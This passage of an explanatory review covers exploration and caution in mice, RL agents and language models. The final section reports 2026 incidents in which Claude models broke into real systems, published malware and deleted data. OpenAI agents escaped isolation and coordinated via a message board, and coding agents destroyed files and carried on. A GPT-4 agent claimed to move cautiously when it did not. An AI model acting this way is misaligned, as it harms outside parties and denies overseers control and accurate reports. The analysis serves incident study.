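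The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum seems to make mice more careful. Akiti and colleagues recorded it in 15 mice and found that it rose around the moment a mouse began to retreat from the object. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. In another 17 mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region. These mice still kept their tails behind them at first, but later exposed them more often than 17 mice that had a sham operation.

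When software split the mice's movement into short recurring units, a cautious approach led straight into a cautious retreat 71% of the time. Destroying the dopamine neurons made both movements rarer but did not change how reliably the retreat followed the approach, so dopamine did not simply trigger the retreat. Akiti and colleagues infer that a mouse settles on how it will retreat before it approaches.

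In one model proposed to explain the results, the mouse starts with a default guess about how dangerous the object is. The guess depends on how physically striking the object is, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals this guess. A mouse needs such a guess because it can't learn from an encounter that kills it.

Suppose the guess starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth on each visit, because nothing bad happens. The threat the mouse expects while it is still approaching starts at zero, and each visit moves it a tenth of the way towards the guess. The expected threat climbs to 0.39 after about ten visits and then falls back towards zero. A mouse that stays away whenever the expected threat exceeds 0.5 will therefore keep visiting and eventually engage with the object. But if the guess starts at 2, the expected threat reaches 0.58 after four visits. The mouse then stops coming, so it never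 learns that the object is harmless.

Akiti and colleagues call the default guess a "shaping bonus", a term from reinforcement learning for an initial value that speeds up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns. Here it makes the new object less attractive, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus does. They also had to add uncertainty to the model to explain why even mice with a low guess begin cautiously.

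Hunger weakens this caution. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) gave nine hungry mice and eight well-fed ones a similar test. The hungry mice didn't visit the object more often, but they spent more time there and exposed their tails for more of that time. Their dopamine response when they retreated was at first about as large as in the well-fed mice, but it faded faster. The object wasn't food, so hunger seems to have made the mice generally bolder, much as a shortage of seeds made the juncos more willing to gamble.

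Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the dopamine causes the caution. Whenever a hungry mouse came near the object, they stimulated the neurons that release dopamine in the tail of the striatum. These mice spent less time at the object than hungry mice without the stimulation. The researchers matched the amount of dopamine to what a foot shock releases, which is similar to the amount a well-fed mouse releases when it first retreats from the object.

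### An agent with a bonus and a fear of death

Shen and Dayan modelled the same 26 mice with a Bayes-adaptive agent. The agent updates its beliefs about how its world works from experience, and it plans ahead, taking into account that it will learn more along the way.

The agent's world consists of the object and a nest, which stands for everywhere else. Before each visit, the agent chooses a cautious approach, which represents the tail-behind posture, or a confident one. It stays at the object for two, three or four steps and then returns to the nest. It plans as if a predator might detect it at the object and it might then fail to escape and die, although none of this happened to the mice.

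The hazard in this model is the probability of detection, which rises with the time spent at the object, as if a predator were gradually noticing its prey. Each step t adds its own risk θₜ, and

hₜ = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θₜ)

If the first three steps add risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the hazard is 0 at the first step, 0.1 at the second and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 at the third. The hazard resets as soon as the agent returns to the nest, so the agent makes many short visits instead of one long one.

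The agent has to estimate the step risks. Each time it stays for two steps undetected, it lowers its estimate of θ₂. This also makes longer visits look safer, because the hazard at every later step includes θ₂. In the example, if the estimate of θ₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the hazard at the third step falls from 0.28 to about 0.22. The agent has to stay for a third step to learn about θ₃ itself.

An estimate falls more slowly when the agent holds it more firmly. Suppose two mice both start with an estimate of 25% for θ₂. The first holds it loosely, as if it had seen one detection in four visits, and the second holds it firmly, as if it had seen ten in 40. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/14, or 7%, and the second's is 10/50, or 20%.

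The agent approaches the object because of an exploration bonus, which Shen and Dayan model as a pool that starts at G₀. Each step at the object gives the agent a fixed fraction of what is left in the pool and reduces the pool by the same amount. A confident step gives more reward than a cautious one, because an agent that isn't watching for predators can examine the object more closely. With their settings, the first confident step gives a reward of 1.1 and the first cautious step gives 0.98, whatever the value of G₀. A larger pool takes longer to run down.

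Unlike the bonuses for Atari agents, this pool refills at a steady rate up to its original level. Shen and Dayan interpret the refilling as forgetting, or as a belief that the object may have changed. They use the pool as a shortcut because a complete calculation, which would derive the bonus from the agent's uncertainty about what the object might offer, would take much more computing.

### Cautious or confident

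An agent that takes the cautious approach is no less likely to be detected, but it is more likely to escape. Suppose a detected mouse dies 10% of the time if it was cautious and 20% of the time if it was confident, and that death costs 10 units. If the pool is still full, a single step at the object is worth the following, on average:

| Believed chance of detection | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
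| 25% (both mice at first) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 20% (firm belief after ten safe visits) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 7% (loose belief after ten safe visits) | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Both mice get the same exploration bonus and should start cautiously, but after ten visits only the one with the loosely held belief should become confident.

Unlike the agent that opened the door to the pit, Shen and Dayan's agent starts with a belief that it could die, so it can weigh the bonus against death without having to die first. The researchers supply this belief by choosing the starting belief that best matches each mouse's behavior.

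### Counting only the worst outcomes

Mice might also differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. Shen and Dayan represent this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

A gamble with a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 10 has a mean of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so an agent that goes by the mean accepts it. An agent with an α of 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes. Half of that tenth are losses of 10 and half are gains of 1, so the average is −4.5 and the agent refuses. Any agent with an α below 0.55 would refuse this gamble.

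Shen and Dayan use a version called nested CVaR, which applies this weighting at every step of the agent's plan. Applying it only once, to the final totals, can lead an agent to depart from its own plan partway through.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

To compare the agent with the mice, Shen and Dayan averaged each mouse's behaviour over long phases and sorted the mice into three groups. They then searched for the settings that made the agent's visits most like each mouse's.

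| Group | Mice | Behaviour | Settings that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Cautious, then confident, with less time at the object later on | Low expected danger on long visits, loosely held; higher α |
| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious, then confident, with no later decline | Between the other two; a large pool or fast refilling |
| Timid | 9 | Cautious throughout | High expected danger on long visits, firmly held; lower α |

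The groups barely differed in how dangerous they expected the second step to be. The best-fitting estimates averaged 28% for timid mice, 26% for intermediate ones and 22% for brave ones. Timid mice differed more from the others in how steeply they expected the danger to rise after that, and in how slowly they revised their expectations.

The pool accounts for the later decline in how often brave mice visit the object. While the pool is nearly full, the agent spends only one step in the nest between visits. Once the pool has run down, the agent has to wait several steps for the bonus to exceed the danger again. Brave mice with a larger fitted pool kept up their frequent visits for longer, and those whose pool refilled faster came back sooner afterwards.

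### How a timid mouse stays timid

A timid mouse can get stuck making short visits and never discover that longer ones are safe, a problem that Shen and Dayan call self-censoring. Short visits teach it something about the second step but nothing directly about the third or fourth. Each visit also uses up some of the exploration bonus, which may run out before the mouse loses its fear.

In the example above, the mouse with the firm belief still estimates a 20% chance of detection after ten visits, so its expected loss from a cautious step is 0.2. If the pool has fallen to a fifth of its original size by then, the bonus for that step is also about 0.2, and the mouse has no reason to leave the nest until the pool refills.

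A timid mouse that avoids an unfamiliar object makes a mistake similar to that of a gambler who gives up on the better slot machine after one unlucky try, although the mouse hasn't even had a bad result. Its behavior also shows that an exploration bonus can fade too soon. The bonus has to last until the agent has collected enough evidence to overcome its fear, and how long that takes depends on how fearful the agent is.

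The refilling pool explains why timid mice kept coming back. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse whose expected threat passes the threshold stays away permanently, but the real timid mice kept making cautious visits, though less often. In Shen and Dayan's model, even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, because each safe visit slightly lowers its estimate of the hazard. The experiment ended too soon to test this. The model also implies that forcing a mouse to stay near the object would make it confident sooner.

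These mice lost nothing by being timid, since there was nothing to gain from the object. Shen and Dayan suggest that cautious animals in a group might learn by watching bolder ones take the risk, and might do better where there are unexpected dangers.

### What the fit leaves open

Shen and Dayan couldn't tell whether timid mice expect more danger or care more about the worst case, because for every mouse they could exchange some pessimism for some risk aversion and get about the same behaviour. In the gamble above, for example, an agent with α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of losing 10 values the gamble at −4.5, as does an agent that goes by the mean and has a 50% chance of losing 10.

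The model fits the behaviour equally well when the risk-aversion parameter α is set to 1 for all the mice and only the expected danger varies. Differences in α alone couldn't explain some behaviour, such as a mouse readily staying for three steps but never for four. So the data give some reason to think that mice hold different beliefs about danger, at least within this model, but no reason to think that they also differ in risk aversion.

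The two kinds of caution should respond differently to experience. A pessimistic belief fades as safe visits accumulate, but an agent with a low α keeps exaggerating whatever danger remains, even after it has learned the true odds. One reviewer of Shen and Dayan's paper pointed out that this difference should make it possible to tell the two apart. Shen and Dayan replied that doing so would probably take a series of different environments, because it is hard to convince an animal that a single environment will never change.

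In the best fits, mice that already knew their object had less expected danger and a smaller bonus pool than brave mice with a new object, as one would expect. They also had a higher α, which is a further reason for doubt, because α should not depend on the object if it describes a lasting trait of the animal.

Another reviewer stressed that the experiment was simple enough to allow many explanations, and that the internal states in the model are only a hypothesis. The model's fit is weak evidence for these states, because Shen and Dayan adjusted nine settings for each mouse (six for the expected danger, plus α, the size of the pool and its refilling rate) to match four or five summary figures. A model with that much freedom should fit most mice closely. Shen and Dayan did not compare it with a rival model, because they knew of no other that deals with the length, frequency and type of visits.

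The reviewer also questioned whether the mice regarded the arena as safe. Shen and Dayan answered that the mice spent much less time in the centre of the arena once the object was there, which suggests that they were mainly avoiding the object.

No predator was present, so the experiment shows only how caution fades when nothing happens. Shen and Dayan's simple rule for updating beliefs works only if the agent is never detected, and they leave open how the mice would behave after being detected. They also note that a clever predator could wait until its prey had stopped expecting it. A brave mouse that had lowered its estimate of the danger after ten safe visits would then be at its most vulnerable, and the timid mouse's reluctance to lower its own estimate would seem sensible.

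### Round trips from a home base

The object in these experiments was small, and a mouse could reach it and get away within seconds. Mice also explore large unfamiliar spaces in stages. In 2009, Fonio, Benjamini and Golani reported that mice with a home cage next to a large arena explored it in repeated round trips. Nothing forced the mice to go out, and they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Over time, their trips grew longer and their movements freer.

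Wexler, Benjamini and Golani (2018), in *Vertical exploration and dimensional modularity in mice*, added a wire mesh that let the mice climb the arena wall. The mice first explored outwards from the doorway, along the edge of the floor. Once they had established this path, they made trips from it towards the centre and up the mesh. Their climbing began with rearing up against the wall. They then climbed straight up, gradually going higher. After reaching the top, they moved sideways along it for longer and longer distances.

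These mice explored outward from places they already knew, somewhat as the simulated Mars rovers did when they were constrained to keep a way back. Shen and Dayan's model offers one possible reason. If danger seems to build up with time away from safety, and each uneventful trip makes it seem smaller, an animal will make short trips first and longer ones later. Shen and Dayan compare this with toddlers in an unfamiliar room, who leave a caregiver's side for longer as they get used to the room.

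A mouse might also make short trips first because it is still learning the route home. Its trips would get longer over time whether it was becoming less afraid or learning the way back, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the mouse takes into account how likely it is to get home.

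## Mice and trained agents in the same maze with a robot predator

The mice that circled a toy block were in no danger, whereas in *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had a robot chase mice across an arena. They also trained learning agents on a simulated copy of the task. The mice and the agents reached the goal about equally often, but the mice were much more careful on the way.

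### A robot that blows air

The arena was a hexagon 2.34 metres across, with obstacles to hide behind. Eight thirsty mice had to cross it to get water. The robot drove towards a mouse whenever it could see one, and otherwise searched hidden spots at random. If it came within about 30 cm of a mouse, it fired a blast of air.

The procedure came from *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024). Mice first spent about four days learning to cross the arena without the robot. The robot itself didn't frighten them. In a pilot test with the air switched off, mice sometimes climbed onto it and rode along. Once the air was on, they typically moved 93 cm away after an encounter, compared with 26 cm before, although only two mice took part.

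In the simulation, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 if the robot caught it. At each step, which lasted a quarter of a second, the agent could move or stay still. The main agent, TDMPC-2, learns a model of its environment and uses that model to plan a few steps ahead.

| | Mice | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal uncaught | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
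| Paths that hugged the walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a run | 14.04 steps | 7.09 steps |

A run counted as a wait if the mouse or agent moved less than a tenth of the arena's width in the first six steps. Two other standard learning methods also produced agents that never waited. The mice avoided the robot after one air blast, whereas the agents usually needed several.

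### Careful mice covered more ground

The 21.3% describes where the agents went after training, so it doesn't measure how much they explored during training. They had trained for 100,000 steps, enough for thousands of crossings, and an agent that has found a short route has no reason to go anywhere else. Unlike the Atari agents, they also had no novelty bonus, although their training encouraged some variety in their actions.

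The mice covered more ground partly because the threat of the robot made them take careful detours. Lai and colleagues found that with the robot present, a mouse's routes fell into about four distinct groups and averaged 418 cm. After the researchers removed the robot, the mice mostly kept to one or two routes along the walls, averaging 340 cm. Because the mice stayed near the walls even without the robot, some of their wall-hugging was probably habit.

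An animal can therefore be cautious and still see more of its surroundings, and an agent can be reckless without seeking novelty. Similarly, simulated Mars rovers learned more when they had to keep a way back. But the maze experiment doesn't show how an exploration bonus would have affected these agents.

The difference in coverage may also be partly an artefact. Han and colleagues plotted only their best-performing agent, because combining agents with different fixed routes could make it look as if they were exploring. Combining eight mice with different habits could create the same false impression, and the researchers don't report coverage for each mouse.

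Caution cost the mice water. They made about 27 crossings per half-hour session with the robot present and 57 after it had gone.

### Why the agents didn't wait

Lai and colleagues saw mice stop behind an obstacle and look round it at the robot before choosing a route. Mice also let the robot see them, retreated towards the entrance until the robot came close, and then ran past it along a wall. This worked because the robot was only about a third as fast as the mice. The researchers picked these examples by hand and acknowledge that a mouse that froze in fear and then fled might look the same.

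Han and colleagues suggest that their agents lacked caution because they had no notion of mortality. Animals evolved under threats that could kill them, whereas a captured agent starts another run. For a rough calculation of how much this could matter, suppose a quick style succeeds 80% of the time and takes 7.09 steps, like the agents, and a careful style succeeds 86% of the time and takes 14.04 steps, like the mice. Every run ends at the water or with a capture.

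| What counts | Quick style | Careful style |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks per 100 steps, with instant restarts | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| Drinks before a first capture that is fatal | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Average score per run, with the agents' discount factor of 0.995 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With instant restarts, the quick style earns nearly twice as much water per step as the careful style, but the careful style earns about 50% more if capture is fatal. The agents, however, were maximizing the discounted score of a single run. The careful style also scores higher on that measure, if it would have protected the agents as well as it protected the mice. A lack of mortality therefore may not fully explain the agents' behavior.

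Another possibility is a lack of memory. At each step, the agent received the robot's position only if the robot was in view, with no record of where it had last been, and Han and colleagues don't describe any memory that would have let the agent keep track. Without memory, an agent that peeked at the robot couldn't use what it saw after ducking back behind an obstacle, as a mouse can, so it would have less reason to stop and look.

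The experimenters also set the penalty for capture equal to the reward, because a drink of water and a puff of air are both fairly mild. The mice had some evidence that the robot couldn't kill them, since they had survived repeated attacks, 178 of which the researchers analysed, though Lai and colleagues argue that they had no way of knowing this. Their caution may owe more to inherited responses to anything that chases them. Han and colleagues likewise point out that mice bring millions of years of evolution to the task, while a neural network starts from nothing.

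### Replaying bad experiences

Han and colleagues then tried to make the agents behave more like mice. Many learning agents store their past experiences and train on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. The researchers made two changes to it, inspired by the way animals learn from trauma:

- They filled a fixed share of each training sample with bad experiences. In a short test, agents learned best when this share was half.
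- They multiplied the penalties in those experiences by 200.

The longer experiments mainly used the larger penalties. These agents took more varied routes and followed the walls more, but they still didn't wait at the entrance. An existing method that replays some experiences more often than others had sped up learning but hadn't changed behaviour much.

If an agent could stay safely at the start, a factor of 200 would make setting out worthwhile only when its chance of success was above 200/201, or 99.5%. Even the mice succeeded only 86% of the time. Han and colleagues chose 200 because smaller factors had little effect and larger ones slowed training, not as an estimate of how bad capture is for a mouse.

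### Why rewarding predictability failed

The researchers next tried surprise minimization, which rewards an agent for staying in situations it can predict. They hoped this would make the agent pause before entering places where the robot might be hiding. They measured surprise as the agent's error in predicting its next state and penalized it. The penalty is essentially the reward that Burda and colleagues gave their curiosity-driven Atari agents, with the sign reversed.

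The agents still didn't wait. When the researchers combined this penalty with the changes to replay, the penalty also seemed to cancel the improvement in the agents' routes. Han and colleagues think the problem is that the penalty treats all surprises alike. Escaping from the robot to a safe place may also surprise an agent, so the penalty discourages the escape.

A penalty at every step also encourages the agent to hurry. If the surprise penalty is 0.02 per step, it totals 0.14 for a run of 7 steps and 0.28 for one of 14. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the rest of the run predictable enough to offset the penalty for the extra steps, and the robot's partly random movement limits how predictable the run can be.

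### Avoiding places where one wrong move is costly

The change that did produce waiting penalized states in which some actions were much better than others. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a in state s. An agent usually learns by moving this estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty from that value:

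target = r + γ × [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α × variance of Q(s′, a) over all actions a]

Here π(s′) is the action that the agent's policy would choose, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot is close, and half the possible moves are worth 0.9 and the other half −0.9. The variance is 0.81, so with an α of 0.2 the penalty is 0.16. Behind an obstacle, where half the moves are worth 0.7 and half 0.5, the variance is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.002. The agent therefore learns to prefer places where a wrong move matters less. Capture penalties 200 times larger could make the variance very large, so the researchers capped it at 1,000.

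Agents with this penalty and the changes to replay waited in 32.4% of runs, slightly more often than the mice. Their runs lasted 13.89 steps on average (an appendix gives 14.25), and they moved about 45% less than the standard agents when they first entered the arena.

The variance that Han and colleagues describe as a measure of uncertainty also measures how much the choice of action matters. A driver on a cliff road may know exactly which way to steer, yet the variance is high because steering the other way would be fatal. At the bottom of the cliff, every action is equally useless and the variance is zero. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from going near the edge but adds nothing once it has fallen. It also penalizes places where one action would bring an unusually large reward, whereas conditional value at risk depends only on the worst outcomes.

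### How mouselike the agents became

The overlap between the places the agents visited and those the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. This overlap is based only on whether both had been to a place, not on how often they went or what they did there, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean they behaved alike.

Han and colleagues don't give a formula for the overlap. If it is the area that both mice and agents visited divided by the area that either visited, the standard agents could have scored at most 21.3/77, or 28%, because they covered so little ground. An agent that wandered over the entire arena would have scored 77%. So most of the improvement could come from covering more ground, without any mouselike caution. They also combined data from two of the changed agents, with different values of α, which probably increased the overlap. The waiting and the length of the runs are better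 evidence that the agents became more cautious.

Han and colleagues don't report how often the changed agents reached the goal without being caught, so the results don't show that the added caution made them safer. The changed agents also used the centre of the arena more than the mice did. Training was unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only with certain settings. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

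The researchers also trained agents directly on recordings of the mice. Two methods reproduced the mice's general routes but not the waiting, and a third, implicit Q-learning, reproduced both. So an agent can learn to wait from examples, although there were too few recordings to train a fully accurate copy of the mice's behaviour.

### A language model in the maze

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4, an early language model by current standards, control the simulated mouse. The model received a picture of the arena and written instructions to reach the goal while avoiding the robot and obstacles. It dodged the robot when the robot was visible but otherwise headed straight for the goal, even while writing that it was "moving cautiously".

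The researchers ran only a few trials because of the cost, and they reported no rates of waiting or capture. They describe the instructions as neutral, but the instructions included a sample answer about moving towards the goal, which may have encouraged the model to keep moving. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a newer model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

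### Machines with a learned fear signal

Other researchers have given agents a separate signal that warns of danger. An early example is *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), which describes how agents can forget disasters. Once an agent learns to avoid a cliff, falls make up less and less of its recent experience. As training continues, its estimates can drift until it walks off the cliff again.

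Their solution was to train a second network, F, to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It always trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so it doesn't forget the dangerous ones. The agent then learns from the target

target = r + highest Q(s′, a) − λ × F(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The penalty can reduce the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in danger. With a λ of 0.5 and an ε of 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that has to work near danger, as many foragers do.

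In one test, an agent earned more the higher it stood on a hill but died if it went over the top. Ordinary agents learned to stop in time but later began going over the top again. Agents with the fear signal stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not help, which fits Han and colleagues' experience with replay.

The warning also has to come early enough. When balancing a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing because their fear signal rose only in the last five steps, when the pole was already certain to fall. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict failure up to 20 steps ahead.

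The researchers also tested the method on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents scored more and died less often than ordinary agents. In Freeway, they learned to cross the road, while ordinary agents scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often, perhaps because they accepted some deaths to score more points. The researchers didn't add an exploration bonus, so the tests don't show whether fear would stop an agent from seeking out dangerous objects, such as skulls, for their novelty.

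An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to predict them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by showing an agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour. The agent compares what it sees with these examples and receives a penalty when they are similar. It learned to avoid death in a simulated walk along a pavement, where dying ended the run but brought no penalty from the task. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. Quolls trained with small toads likewise learned about a danger that might otherwise have killed them.

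### Fear and curiosity in vehicles

Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) combined fear with curiosity to train self-driving ground vehicles in *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*. Their method encouraged a vehicle to explore unknown areas while limiting actions that looked dangerous. It also adjusted how often each experience was replayed, based on how threatening and unfamiliar the experience was. They report that vehicles learned from less data and reached their goals more often, both in simulation and in the real world.

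Two of the same researchers took part in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, in which unfamiliarity makes a car more cautious. The system computes

fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the car later learns from what the expert did. If the threshold ranges from 0.6 in familiar traffic to 0.2 in very unfamiliar traffic, a fear level of 0.4 triggers a takeover only when the traffic is unfamiliar enough to lower the threshold below 0.4.

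The researchers tested the trained cars in 100 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles made to drive more dangerously. The cars collided in 13.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for an ordinary learning agent and 29.0% for an earlier method with a fear signal. A small physical vehicle reached its goal in all 80 indoor trials, while the ordinary agent did so in 47. These comparisons don't separate the effect of curiosity from the effect of the expert's help. *Brain-SAD* (2026) also uses fear to constrain a driving policy, and its estimate of danger changes with the traffic.

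The fear signal can be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, which is when a car may need it most. The method also depends on having a good expert. In the recorded-traffic tests, the expert was another agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation, where it could crash and start again.

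## Language models trained with curiosity bonuses, and agents on live systems

Language models also learn by trial and error in settings where mistakes have almost no consequences, and some researchers now add curiosity bonuses to this training. In 2026, language models working as agents (carrying out tasks with software tools) broke into real organisations' computer systems. The evidence on curiosity bonuses and the evidence on these break-ins come from different models and different kinds of task, so together they do not establish a link.

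### Why training narrows the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each final result. A common method, GRPO, scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and six of them succeed by the same familiar route. After training, the model uses that route more often and is less likely to find a different one. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

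Researchers often track this narrowing through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a collapse in entropy to less varied answers and less reliable confidence. But according to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a fall in entropy may mean that the model has lost useful solutions or only that it has stopped making certain errors.

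The drawback appears when a model gets many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained one solves B only 23% of the time. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes studies that found this pattern in real models.

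Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the narrowing begins during training. Their models at first solved problems faster than an untrained model given the same number of attempts, but eventually solved fewer. They also tried fewer different answers to problems they had never solved. Training doesn't directly push the models toward any answer on those problems, so the narrowing must have spread from problems they could already solve.

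Song and colleagues responded with a count-based bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given the same final answer to a problem. Counting is practical here because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. The bonus helped models solve more training problems but didn't reliably help on new ones. There is little reason to revisit a wrong answer in mathematics, because it stays wrong, unlike a losing slot machine, which may pay next time. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus, which turns it into a penalty once N exceeds 4, gave better results on new problems.

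### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to count whole chains of reasoning instead of final answers. Their software sorted the chains into cells by similarity, but most landed in the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one from another. They therefore used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

B = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

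Here pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th word or word fragment of its answer, and T is the answer's length. If these probabilities are typically about 0.9, B is 0.11. If they are about 0.7, B is 0.36. The model then receives

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, α is a scaling factor and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. With r at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω and α at 1, and κ at 4, the bonus can't exceed 0.25:

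| | Confident answer (B = 0.11) | Surprising answer (B = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.75 |

Training rewards surprising correct answers the most and penalizes confident mistakes the most. The bonus is capped so that the model can't earn more from strange nonsense than from a correct answer.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for uncertainty. They trained several estimators of future reward on different samples of the model's attempts and used the spread of the estimates as the bonus. They proved that this spread matches a count-based bonus in a simplified class of environments.

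The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and four sets of competition mathematics problems. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

| Problem set | GRPO | GRPO with surprise bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Average | 48.2% | 50.6% |

These gains are modest, since 2.5 percentage points is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem AIME set. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as expected if its answers had become more varied. The uncertainty bonus, tested with a different training method and 16 estimators, raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%.

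The surprise bonus helped only if its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then removed it abruptly. For the timid mice, by contrast, the risk was that the bonus would run out too soon.

Under ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it stayed less confident in the wrong ones.

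None of this exposes the model to irreversible harm. A wrong attempt earns a low score and uses some computing time, and then the software discards it. The bonus in CDE also rewards unusual text regardless of what that text would do outside the exercise, but text from an agent connected to a network can be a command.

### Agents that broke into real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

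| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | A replica of the internet, until near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
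| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents in July and attributed them mainly to operational failures. It revised this explanation in September, after finding that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

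The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when told unmistakably that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

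The internal research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if it tended to repeat its earlier decisions to continue, it might have continued indefinitely.

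In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during security tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents shared discoveries through an improvised message board and sometimes adopted one another's goals.

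Coding agents have also caused more ordinary damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses users' reports of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Rollback can restore a saved file but can't undo a leak. In 40% of cases where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, at least some of the loss was permanent. In 68% of cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These figures cover only reported accidents, so they don't show how often agents damage files.

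### Did a novelty bonus contribute?

There is no published evidence that a novelty bonus contributed to any of these incidents, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names one among the causes. The companies haven't published every detail of their training rewards, so this doesn't rule one out.

The agents' behaviour also shows little sign of novelty-seeking. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions and spent more than 1,300 further actions getting its software published. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, although a test would have taken little effort. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise, which an agent drawn to unfamiliar systems for their own sake would have had no reason to do. It tried eight times after accidentally making the exercise impossible, but the command to quit didn't work.

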